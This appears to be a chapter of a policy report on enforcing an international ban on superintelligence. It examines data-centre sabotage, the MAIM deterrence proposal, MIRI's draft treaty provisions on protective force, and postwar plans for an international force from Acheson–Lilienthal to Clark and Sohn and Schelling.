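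The biggest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

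These estimates are for the world's largest computers. A developer could break a low legal limit with far less equipment. A thousand H100 chips can perform 10^24 operations in about a month. They come in about 125 servers, which would fit in a large room. With cooling, they draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but that is doubtful for one this small.

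Chips are very hard to replace, which helps the enforcer. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of those in a couple of plants, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits. Iran could build new centrifuges after each attack, but a country cut off from these suppliers could not soon build new chips of the same quality. China is trying to copy the whole supply chain, but its progress has been slow so far.

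Research needs the least equipment. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but a small one might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Such researchers' discoveries can reduce the number of chips a forbidden model requires. If better methods halved that number every year (an assumed rate), a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about ten after a decade, and bombing data centres would achieve little.

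### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

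Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be slow. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (a zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. A few drones had put data centres out of use for more than six months.

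The attacks did much less damage to the work the data centres had been doing. Most customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI developer could save its model in the same way, but moving its training would be harder, because a large run needs thousands of linked chips and few data centres have that many to spare. Destroying its data centre might therefore delay the developer by months, provided the enforcer also kept it from renting or buying replacements.

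### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The three consider the possibility of *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it and keeps control of it may be able to dominate all the others, while a state that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. Rival states have reason to fear both outcomes, so the three expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

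They want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of measures, so that each side can tell how far the other has gone.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; spying on staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; secretly degrading a training run; making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant; deleting code |
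| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it is complete rather than to retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that has become less favourable to MAIM since the 2026 war.

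Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They would improve their cyberattacks so that they would not need to use missiles. They would also open their sites to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, so that rivals do not attack a data centre that merely runs chatbots. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

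The first two conditions require a government to leave some of its most valuable property exposed to its main rival. It might accept this if its rival did the same and each could check that the other had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even then the arrangement would probably not last, because chips and training methods keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will give states a reason to accept inspections and time to set them up, and do not intend it to last for decades.

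### Can rivals see the dangerous moment?

The main warning sign in this plan is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Suppose one AI could do excellent research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of work would take a year. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a recursion as a red line, an act that would clearly justify sabotage.

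The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals would notice a forbidden project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may be poor measures of progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because its makers had relied on better methods rather than more equipment. China might also stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a forbidden project and attack. Faced with an unclear warning, each side might strike early for fear that the other was about to.

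There may be no single moment that signals when to intervene. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI. From outside, a laboratory where AI does most of the research would look much like one where it does all of it.

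AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether such red lines would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. For instance, a limit on training operations is easy to state but is a poor guide to whether AI is doing the research. A ban on "fully autonomous research" is closer to the danger, but people can argue over what counts as "fully" autonomous.

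Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "devastating", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits through regular talks, and a minor act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about visibility. Everyone would notice a power grid failure, but a recursion would begin inside a laboratory. A rival can hardly enforce even a precise limit if it cannot tell when someone has crossed it. Inspections would help a lot, but the plan would then depend on cooperation as well as threats.

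The dispute over speed matters even more. MIRI's David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice. If the recursion takes six months, the rival has four left to confirm what it found, decide what to do and attack. If it takes three weeks, it will be over before the rival notices. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so a cautious enforcer would have to act well before one began, when the evidence is weakest.

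### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well try to complete it. Such sabotage resembles Iklé's restorative measures, which leave a caught violator no worse off than if it had obeyed.

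Suppose success would be worth 100 units to the racing state, and sabotage would waste 1 unit of its spending. Racing then benefits the state on average unless the chance of sabotage is above 100/101, or about 99%. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can increase the loss by attacking in stages and by forcing the state to spend heavily on protection. If the loss rose to 25 units, a chance of sabotage above 80% would be enough to deter it. They add that a state that fortifies its project and refuses all talks has revealed its intentions, which would make stronger action easier to justify.

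Sabotage may physically stop a project even if it deters nobody. Without deterrence, though, the enforcer would have to keep succeeding, as in a campaign of air strikes, and each attack would give a nuclear-armed opponent another reason to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

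Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely both to start a preventive war and to take the threat of one seriously. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly improving explosively.

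Evidence of that kind might come too late, a serious weakness in a plan that relies on timely sabotage. Covert sabotage between the superpowers is credible because both already spy on each other's technology, but the upper steps of the ladder are much less so.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather not rely on such threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend that the United States make itself more resilient to whatever rivals do with advanced AI. This avoids the danger of attacking a nuclear power, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it could not enforce a ban.

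### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence because it expects the result to kill everyone. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent.

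Article XII allows the use of force, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, under the name *protective actions*. It justifies them as "pre-emptive" self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This legal basis is weak because most of the actions would be preventive, since the target would be about to train a model rather than to attack someone.

A member may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The draft does not define credible evidence or require the member to show it to anyone before acting.

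The draft makes force a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it waives these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Since 10,000 chips can reach the training limit in about three days, an enforcer could describe almost any secret run as time-sensitive. The dispute procedure is fast by arms control standards, but it still gives an accused member five days to explain itself.

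The enforcer must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it a lot of discretion. A much firmer rule bars members from using a protective action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or pursuing broader military goals. This would have ruled out most of the aims Trump announced when he attacked Iran in February 2026. Permanent occupation is also forbidden, but temporary occupation is not.

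The enforcer must publish a statement when the action begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targets, set out the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. This could reduce the risk of escalation, because the party under attack would know how to end the attack. The statement does not have to include the evidence. For example, the United States could have published one after bombing al-Shifa without releasing anything about its soil sample.

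The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target gives up its chips or someone verifies their destruction, or when the enforcer decides that the threat is over. Members also promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or retaliate against them, but a government may well dispute that the bombing of its data centre was measured.

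Finally, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. If it was not, the Council may call for sanctions on the enforcer, demand that it give up AI hardware or recommend protective actions against it. These penalties would be serious for a small country but close to meaningless for the two countries on the Council, because its decisions must be unanimous and either country could veto a penalty against itself.

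### The website's version

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another draft of Article XII with the same triggers, permitted actions and limits. The main difference is that the website's draft also requires the Council to report the findings of its review to a conference of all the parties. The conference could not overrule the Council, but other governments would at least learn what the Council had concluded.

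The website also uses "shall" for the enforcer's duties, where the report uses the plain present tense ("Parties minimize collateral harm"). Treaty drafters normally use "shall" to mark a binding duty, so the report's wording could be read as weaker. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes these duties as obligations, so the weaker reading is probably not intended. The website is less consistent about who certifies that a threat has ended. It names a body called ISIA in one clause and another called AIAI elsewhere, whereas the report assigns the task to "the coalition".

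### Who judges the evidence?

In both versions, each member decides for itself whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the Council judges it only afterwards. This suits a violation that could be over in days. It also repeats the arrangement that failed over al-Shifa and Iraq.

The agreement would give members better information than those governments had. It provides for monitored chips, protection for whistleblowers and challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request. Scher and colleagues do not include a rule that an enforcer must use such an inspection before acting, unless the host refuses entry. Such a rule would prevent many mistakes and delay action by about a day.

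### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, so a non-member would keep its right of self-defence, and its allies could help it fight back. The promise not to retaliate would not bind any of them. Article XII nevertheless allows attacks on non-members, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

The MIRI team hopes to make such attacks rare. Members would share computing power for safe uses and help poorer countries with the costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips, and their existing ones would wear out or become obsolete. Cutting off the chip supply is the strongest part of the plan, because an enforcer would have little to bomb in a country with few chips. It would work much less well against a country that already had a large stock, and the team considers it vital that such countries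 join.

The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy such rules. But North Korea built its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and the effort to stop Iran led to a war.

### If the United States or China breaks the agreement

A challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country would still have considerable evidence, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any monitored training run, and both countries would receive all the information that the agreement's technical staff collected.

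With that evidence, the wronged country could legally take protective action on its own. It would then face the same choice as under MAIM, between accepting a dangerous project and attacking a nuclear power. The agreement would make cheating easier to detect and clarify for both sides what counts as a violation, but it would not make the attack safer.

Scher and colleagues mention alternatives they left out of the draft. The two countries could build switches into their chip clusters that let either one permanently shut down the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner withdrew from the agreement.

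A shutdown switch would be far faster than a military operation and much less likely to kill anyone. But each government would have to trust its main rival with the power to disable chips that its hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on. A false alarm or a hacker could also disable them. Approvals that expire would be safer, because the chips could resume work once the countries had settled the dispute. Neither method would affect chips the violator had hidden before anyone installed the controls.

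## Postwar plans for an international force

Between 1945 and 1962, governments and scholars drew up several plans for an enforcer that would belong to no single country. Some relied on soldiers lent by national armies, and one, published in 1946, had no soldiers. Others proposed a *supranational force*, an armed body under an international authority that can act inside states without their consent.

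### International ownership of dangerous plants

Five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who oversaw the work at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

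*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a promise not to use atomic weapons would be worth little, and that inspectors could not make it safe to rely on. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The report adds that countries with their own atomic programmes would compete for the few rich uranium deposits, which might create intolerable tension between them.

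*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving all the dangerous work, from mining uranium to making bomb material, to an international Atomic Development Authority. Countries could still do safer research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. This division would make violations easier to recognise. Inspectors who found a uranium mine outside the Authority's control would know it was a violation without having to establish its purpose.

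The Authority would have no army, and its security would depend on where it put its plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other governments would know it was preparing for war and could respond alone or together.

Suppose Arden seizes a plant and needs a year to make its first bomb. If its rivals take a month to work out what has happened and then seize the plants on their own soil, Arden will have a bomb only a month before they do. They also have eleven months to make Arden give the plant back. In Iklé's terms, seizing the other plants is only a restorative measure, because it returns everyone to the arms race the plan was meant to prevent.

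The balance would take years to build. The consultants expected the American monopoly on atomic weapons to end within five to twenty years anyway. Until the Authority had plants elsewhere, the existing ones would stay in the United States, which would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during that period. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet government good reason to distrust the plan.

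### Baruch's punishments and Gromyko's ban

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership but wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He listed offences that should bring severe and certain punishment, including possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the Authority's plants and wilful interference with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment.

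Baruch demanded that punishment for violations be certain, but he did not say who would carry it out. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Acheson thought the demand added nothing to the treaty and would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would still have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rule.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries that joined would destroy all their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators at home within six. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto.

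The Soviet Union had reasons to prefer this order. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory to a uranium survey early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. American allies held most of the votes in the UN, so they would probably have had a large say in deciding when that point had been reached. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, argues that the United States could be more relaxed about the veto because it could count on this majority. He also traces Soviet concern for sovereignty to two German invasions and the Western powers' intervention in the Russian civil war.

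The American reasons were just as serious. Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. A secret Soviet programme might then have produced the only bombs in the world. The Soviet Union did have a secret programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

A Soviet speech to the UN, *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, pointed out that most of the commission agreed in principle on destroying the stocks of bombs. The dispute was over whether to destroy them before or after setting up controls. At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed the main lines of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections but still left any punishment to the Security Council, subject to the veto, and neither plan took effect.

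### The contingents promised in Article 43

The UN Charter already contained a plan for a force. During the war, President Roosevelt had wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to act as "Four Policemen". According to Geib, Stalin doubted that Europe would accept China in this role. The Charter instead gave the Security Council authority over troops from any member.

In Article 43 of the United Nations Charter, all members promise to make armed forces, assistance and rights of passage available to the Security Council, on terms set out in special agreements. Article 45 adds that members must hold some air force units ready for urgent action. In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of senior officers from the five permanent members, to determine how this would work.

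The committee reported on 30 April 1947. The officers fully agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles, according to the annotated text in the United Nations' *Article 43*. The permanent members would at first supply most of the troops, from their best-trained units. Each contingent would stay under national command until the Council called on it. The committee would then direct overall strategy, but national officers would lead their own troops and could contact their governments directly "on all matters". Under another agreed article, the force should, whenever possible, act in time to forestall an attack.

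Under these terms, a government could have told its general to stop at any moment, so the force would not have been supranational. Even this modest arrangement failed because of disputes over the remaining articles. The table shows the four most important.

| Question | Text backed by the United States | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of contributions | Comparable overall, but with different mixes of land, sea and air forces | Equal in size and composition, with exceptions by special decision |
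| Bases | A general guarantee that the force could use members' available bases | Assistance and rights of passage, with no mention of bases |
| Location when not in use | Anywhere a member had a legal right to station troops | Inside the member's own frontiers, except in some former enemy countries |
| Withdrawal after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates set by the Security Council | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise |

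Britain and China supported the American position on all four points. France supported it on the first and last but proposed its own wording on bases and locations.

On 6 June 1947 Gromyko defended equal contributions in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947). He argued that the Charter gave the five permanent members equal responsibility for peace, so none should have a privileged position in the force. The American text would have let the United States and Britain supply most of the aircraft and ships, and so control the parts of the force that could travel furthest. But strict equality would have limited every contribution to what the weakest member could provide. For example, China had no aircraft carriers, so the other four could not have contributed any without a special exception.

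The disputes over bases and locations followed the same pattern. The American text was better for speed and reach, because a force confined to its members' home territory would be slow to get to a distant crisis. It would also have given UN approval to a worldwide network of mostly American and British bases. The previous August, the Soviet government had complained about Allied troops in friendly countries and asked the Council to demand details of them. Only Poland joined it in voting to discuss the matter, according to the United Nations yearbook.

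The dispute over withdrawal was about the veto. If the Council had to set the date, a permanent member whose troops were in another country could veto any decision to send them home. The Soviet text reversed the default, so troops had to leave unless the Council voted to let them stay. The Iran deal's snapback clause later used the same device for sanctions.

### How large a force?

The Council asked for provisional estimates of the total force. The officers sent them on 30 June and made clear that the estimates did not commit their governments. The figures below appeared in The Harvard Crimson's news item *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*.

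| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| Army divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

China agreed with the British figures. According to *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O* (1947), in New Zealand's Chronicle (Levin), the Soviet Union called it "impossible" to give even a preliminary estimate before the Council had settled the principles. It submitted an estimate within a month, but the principles remained in dispute.

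The American estimate was easily the largest, especially in the air and at sea. An American division had roughly 14,000 men, so the proposed twenty divisions would have had about 280,000. That was enough to defeat most small countries but far too few to defeat the Soviet Union, which Western governments then believed had about 175 divisions (probably an exaggeration, since many were understrength). The veto would have kept the force from being used against the Soviet Union in any case.

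American generals also had doubts about lending troops. Matthew Ridgway, the army's representative on the Military Staff Committee, recommended in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (1947) that the US Army supply just two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 men with their supporting units. He chose two divisions because a smaller unit would probably have served under a foreign commander, and he feared that a Russian one would waste American lives. The American public might then force a withdrawal, and the operation could collapse. He also warned that once the Council had called on the troops, the United States could no longer use them elsewhere, even in an emergency of its own.

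Ridgway wrote this in a secret memorandum, so it is good evidence of what he thought. It suggests that the Soviet Union was not the only obstacle. Even if Gromyko had accepted the American text, the force would have depended on governments that wanted to lend it as little as they could.

The Council stopped discussing the report in July 1947, after it failed to agree on the size of contributions. A year later the committee's Soviet chairman reported that the committee could make no further progress until the Council settled the principles (Vasiliev, 1948, *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*). No member has ever signed an Article 43 agreement, so the Council had no troops of its own to send to Korea in 1950.

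### Clark and Sohn's Peace Force

Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, proposed a much more ambitious plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They wanted every country to give up its armed forces over about ten years and keep only lightly armed police. To stop anyone from rearming, the UN would have a Peace Force under an Executive Council in which no country had a veto.

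The revised edition of 1960 gave this force 200,000 to 600,000 full-time soldiers and a part-time reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. They would be volunteers who served the UN directly, so no government could call them home. No country's citizens could make up more than 3% of the force. At its largest, the full-time force could therefore include at most 18,000 Americans and 18,000 Russians, and it would need recruits from at least 34 countries.

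Clark and Sohn also wanted the UN to divide the world into 11 to 20 regions and station 5% to 10% of the full-time force in each. With 600,000 soldiers, that means 30,000 to 60,000 per region. This would put some troops fairly close to any crisis, but the commander would have to bring in most of the force from other regions to fight a large country.

The Peace Force would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate UN authority would keep a reserve of them, and the General Assembly could release them only if someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. This arrangement would make it harder for a rebellious general to threaten the world, but it would also mean that the weapons could not be used against a country that was rebuilding only its conventional forces, however large they became.

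The plan would have been expensive. The UN's operation in the Congo, which began in 1960, cost about $10 million a month for some 20,000 troops, and several governments refused to pay their share. Bloomfield's *Foreword* (1963), which introduced a collection of studies on international forces, says the operation brought the UN to the verge of bankruptcy. At the same cost per soldier, a force of 600,000 would have cost $3.6 billion a year, not including heavy weapons. Clark and Sohn therefore wanted to give the UN its own tax revenue.

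### The superpowers adopt the idea

A similar idea entered American policy in early 1960, when Secretary of State Christian Herter said that general disarmament would require an international force that would grow as national armies shrank. Bloomfield said this amounted to limited world government under another name, and suspected that the officials who proposed it did not fully understand what it implied. They had little research to draw on. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the engineer Jerome Wiesner wrote that even the secret literature contained little about the substance of arms limitation.

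On 20 September 1961, the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, published a joint statement of principles for disarmament. Under these principles, countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and would supply people for a UN peace force, which had to be able to "deter or suppress" any illegal threat or use of arms. Inspectors would have access wherever they needed it, without a veto.

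But McCloy and Zorin had left out a sentence on which they could not agree. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons that countries kept as well as the ones they destroyed. Otherwise a government could publicly destroy a thousand bombers while hiding another thousand. Zorin replied that this would amount to control over armaments and would help foreign spies while countries were still armed. Both had a point, because inspectors would need a list of the remaining weapons, and an enemy could use the same list to choose targets.

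Five days later, President Kennedy presented an American plan, *Freedom from War*, to the General Assembly. In the first of its three stages, the United States and the Soviet Union would each reduce their forces to 2.1 million people. In the second, countries would make further cuts and set up the UN Peace Force. By the end of the third, no state would be strong enough to challenge that force. The plan did not specify how large the force would be, who would command it or whether it would have nuclear weapons.

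The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 proposed national contingents under a joint command, with equal representation for Western, communist and neutral countries. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had concluded from the Congo operation that no single UN official could be impartial. This arrangement would have protected each group of countries from the other two, but the command might have been unable to agree on any orders. The negotiations made no progress, and after the Cuban missile crisis that October the Soviet Union and the United States turned to smaller agreements, including a partial ban on nuclear tests.

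### Schelling's questions

Schelling noticed that advocates of disarmament said very little about how the force would fight. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) asks whether a world authority would have the same problems as the existing nuclear powers. Its threats might not be credible, an enemy might destroy its weapons in a surprise attack, and its members might be unable to agree on a grave decision when a violation was small or gradual.

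He returned to the subject in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), which concerns the force's relations with the industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding one for themselves even though each had a single government.

The hardest case for such a force is a large industrial state that begins to rearm. In a disarmed world of the 1960s, for example, the United States might expel the inspectors and reopen its tank and aircraft factories. The force could then occupy the country, bomb the factories, threaten nuclear retaliation or let other countries rearm too.

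Occupation would stop the rearmament most reliably, but it takes many people. RAND researcher James Quinlivan later found that governments had needed about 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants in some of the hardest campaigns to restore order. For the 180 million Americans of 1960, that ratio means 3.6 million. Clark and Sohn's force would have had at most 1.8 million, including the whole reserve. That might have been enough if most Americans had cooperated, as most Germans and Japanese did after 1945, but Germany and Japan had just lost a world war.

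The force could try to seize only the capital and the main factories. This would take fewer people, but the government could move, and engineers could start again elsewhere.

*Bombing the factories* would be easier at first but would quickly become harder. American industry built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. At the 1944 rate, it could build as many aircraft in about two weeks as American officers proposed in 1947 for the entire UN air force. The international force would therefore have to make a preventive strike on a great power early, when the only evidence might be new machine tools in a car factory.

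*Nuclear retaliation* needs few soldiers, but the threat may be hard to believe. In the 1950s the United States had relied on "massive retaliation", the threat of a nuclear response to lesser attacks. Critics doubted that any president would start a nuclear war over a small incident. An international council would probably find it even harder to destroy Chicago because the United States had built 200 tanks. If the council did nothing, the Americans could practice what Schelling called "nibbling aggression" by building 200 more, and no single addition would seem to justify destroying a city.

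A smaller nuclear threat, such as one against an isolated military base, might be more credible. The force might also need nuclear weapons to survive, because a country that had secretly kept ten bombs could threaten a force that had none. But an authority with the world's only nuclear weapons could dictate to everyone, so governments would want very firm control over it before they gave up their own.

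*Letting others rearm* would require the least of the force. Schelling had argued in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so peace would depend on whether the first to rearm could win before the others caught up. If a head start of a few months was decisive, each country would have reason to rearm as soon as it suspected a rival of doing so. An international force might make such a race less likely by delaying whoever started first, even if it could not defeat that country.

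The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has replied that Schelling exaggerated this danger. It argues that great powers that had agreed to disarm would already have concluded that nuclear weapons were of little military use, so they would be less tempted to rebuild them and less frightened when a rival did. They would also have set up a strong enforcement system with a rapid conventional response. The first argument is plausible, although a later government might not share the views of the one that signed the treaty. The second assumes that an effective force already exists, but Schelling was asking how to create one.

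### An attack on the force, or no order to fight

A country that planned to rearm might begin by attacking the force. Suppose the force has one main base in each of 11 regions and a rebellious state has hidden ten nuclear bombs. If each bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a base, a surprise attack would leave the force with two bases on average. The state might not need a bomb for the base within its own borders, because it could surround that base and cut off its electricity.

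Spreading the force across more, smaller bases would make it harder to destroy. The force could also hide its nuclear weapons in submarines, as the United States began to do in 1960. But submarines would make the force harder for governments to control, because a few crews would have the world's only usable nuclear weapons, far from anyone who could stop them.

The force might also survive but receive no orders. Suppose five commissioners vote on any attack, and each has an 80% chance of voting yes when the accusation is true. If they decide independently, the attack will be approved only 33% of the time under a unanimity rule, but 94% of the time under a majority rule. A potential violator would take the threat of attack much more seriously under the majority rule.

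But if each commissioner also has a 20% chance of voting to attack when the accusation is false, a majority would approve a mistaken attack about 6% of the time, while a unanimous vote for one would happen only about one time in 3,000. Votes are rarely independent, because commissioners see the same evidence and talk to one another. This makes both unanimous action and unanimous error more likely than the example suggests.

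*Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* does not assume any particular chain of command. Schelling joked that distrustful politicians might appoint several generals to rule on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion. He also noted that NATO could not openly plan for some crises because they were too politically sensitive. An international force would probably find this harder, since every country it might have to fight would also help to govern it. Its staff could hardly publish a plan to invade the Soviet Union when they needed the Soviet delegate to approve their budget. Without such plans, though, the force would respond late to every crisis.

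### Politics and military logic

Article 43 failed for political reasons. The plan was militarily sound for use against weak states, where a few divisions and several hundred aircraft would often have been enough. But it depended on the five permanent members agreeing each time on whom to fight. The UN's founders had accepted that the force would not be deployed when the members disagreed.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have required the great powers to agree at the start to hand over their mines and plants, but if one of them later seized a plant, the others could have responded without a vote. This was reasonable when making a bomb after a seizure took about a year, but it would work much less well against a five-day breakout from 60% enriched uranium. The plan failed because neither superpower would act first.

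Baruch assumed that a great power would agree in advance to its own punishment. This was politically unlikely, and it made little military sense because nobody could have punished the Soviet Union without starting another world war. Gromyko's plan offered even weaker enforcement because it relied on each government to punish its own violators, when the most likely violator was a government.

Clark and Sohn's plan and *Freedom from War* both required the great powers to reach a single agreement on almost everything, then give up the military strength they would need to back out. Both plans failed politically before anyone could test them. Even with full agreement, they would have provided little protection against violations during the years of disarmament. Suppose a great power begins with 100 units of military strength and gives up ten a year, while the international force gains three a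 year. The force would not overtake it until late in the eighth year. If two such powers broke the agreement together, the force would not overtake their combined strength until late in the ninth.

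## Host states or a supranational force

Most of the postwar planners wanted a force strong enough to fight governments. Alexander Hamilton had argued in 1787 that a union would not last long if it had to fight its own members, and that it should govern people directly instead. For a ban on a technology, governing people directly means sending police to the laboratory instead of bombing the country. The police could belong to the host state or to a supranational force.

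### Hamilton on coercing governments

Under the first constitution of the United States, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money and soldiers but could not make them comply, and often they didn't. Urging New Yorkers to adopt a stronger constitution, Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 15* that a law without a penalty is only advice. A government can impose a penalty in two ways, "by the coercion of the magistracy, or by the coercion of arms". Courts and their officers can arrest people but not states, so a union that makes rules for states has to enforce them with an army.

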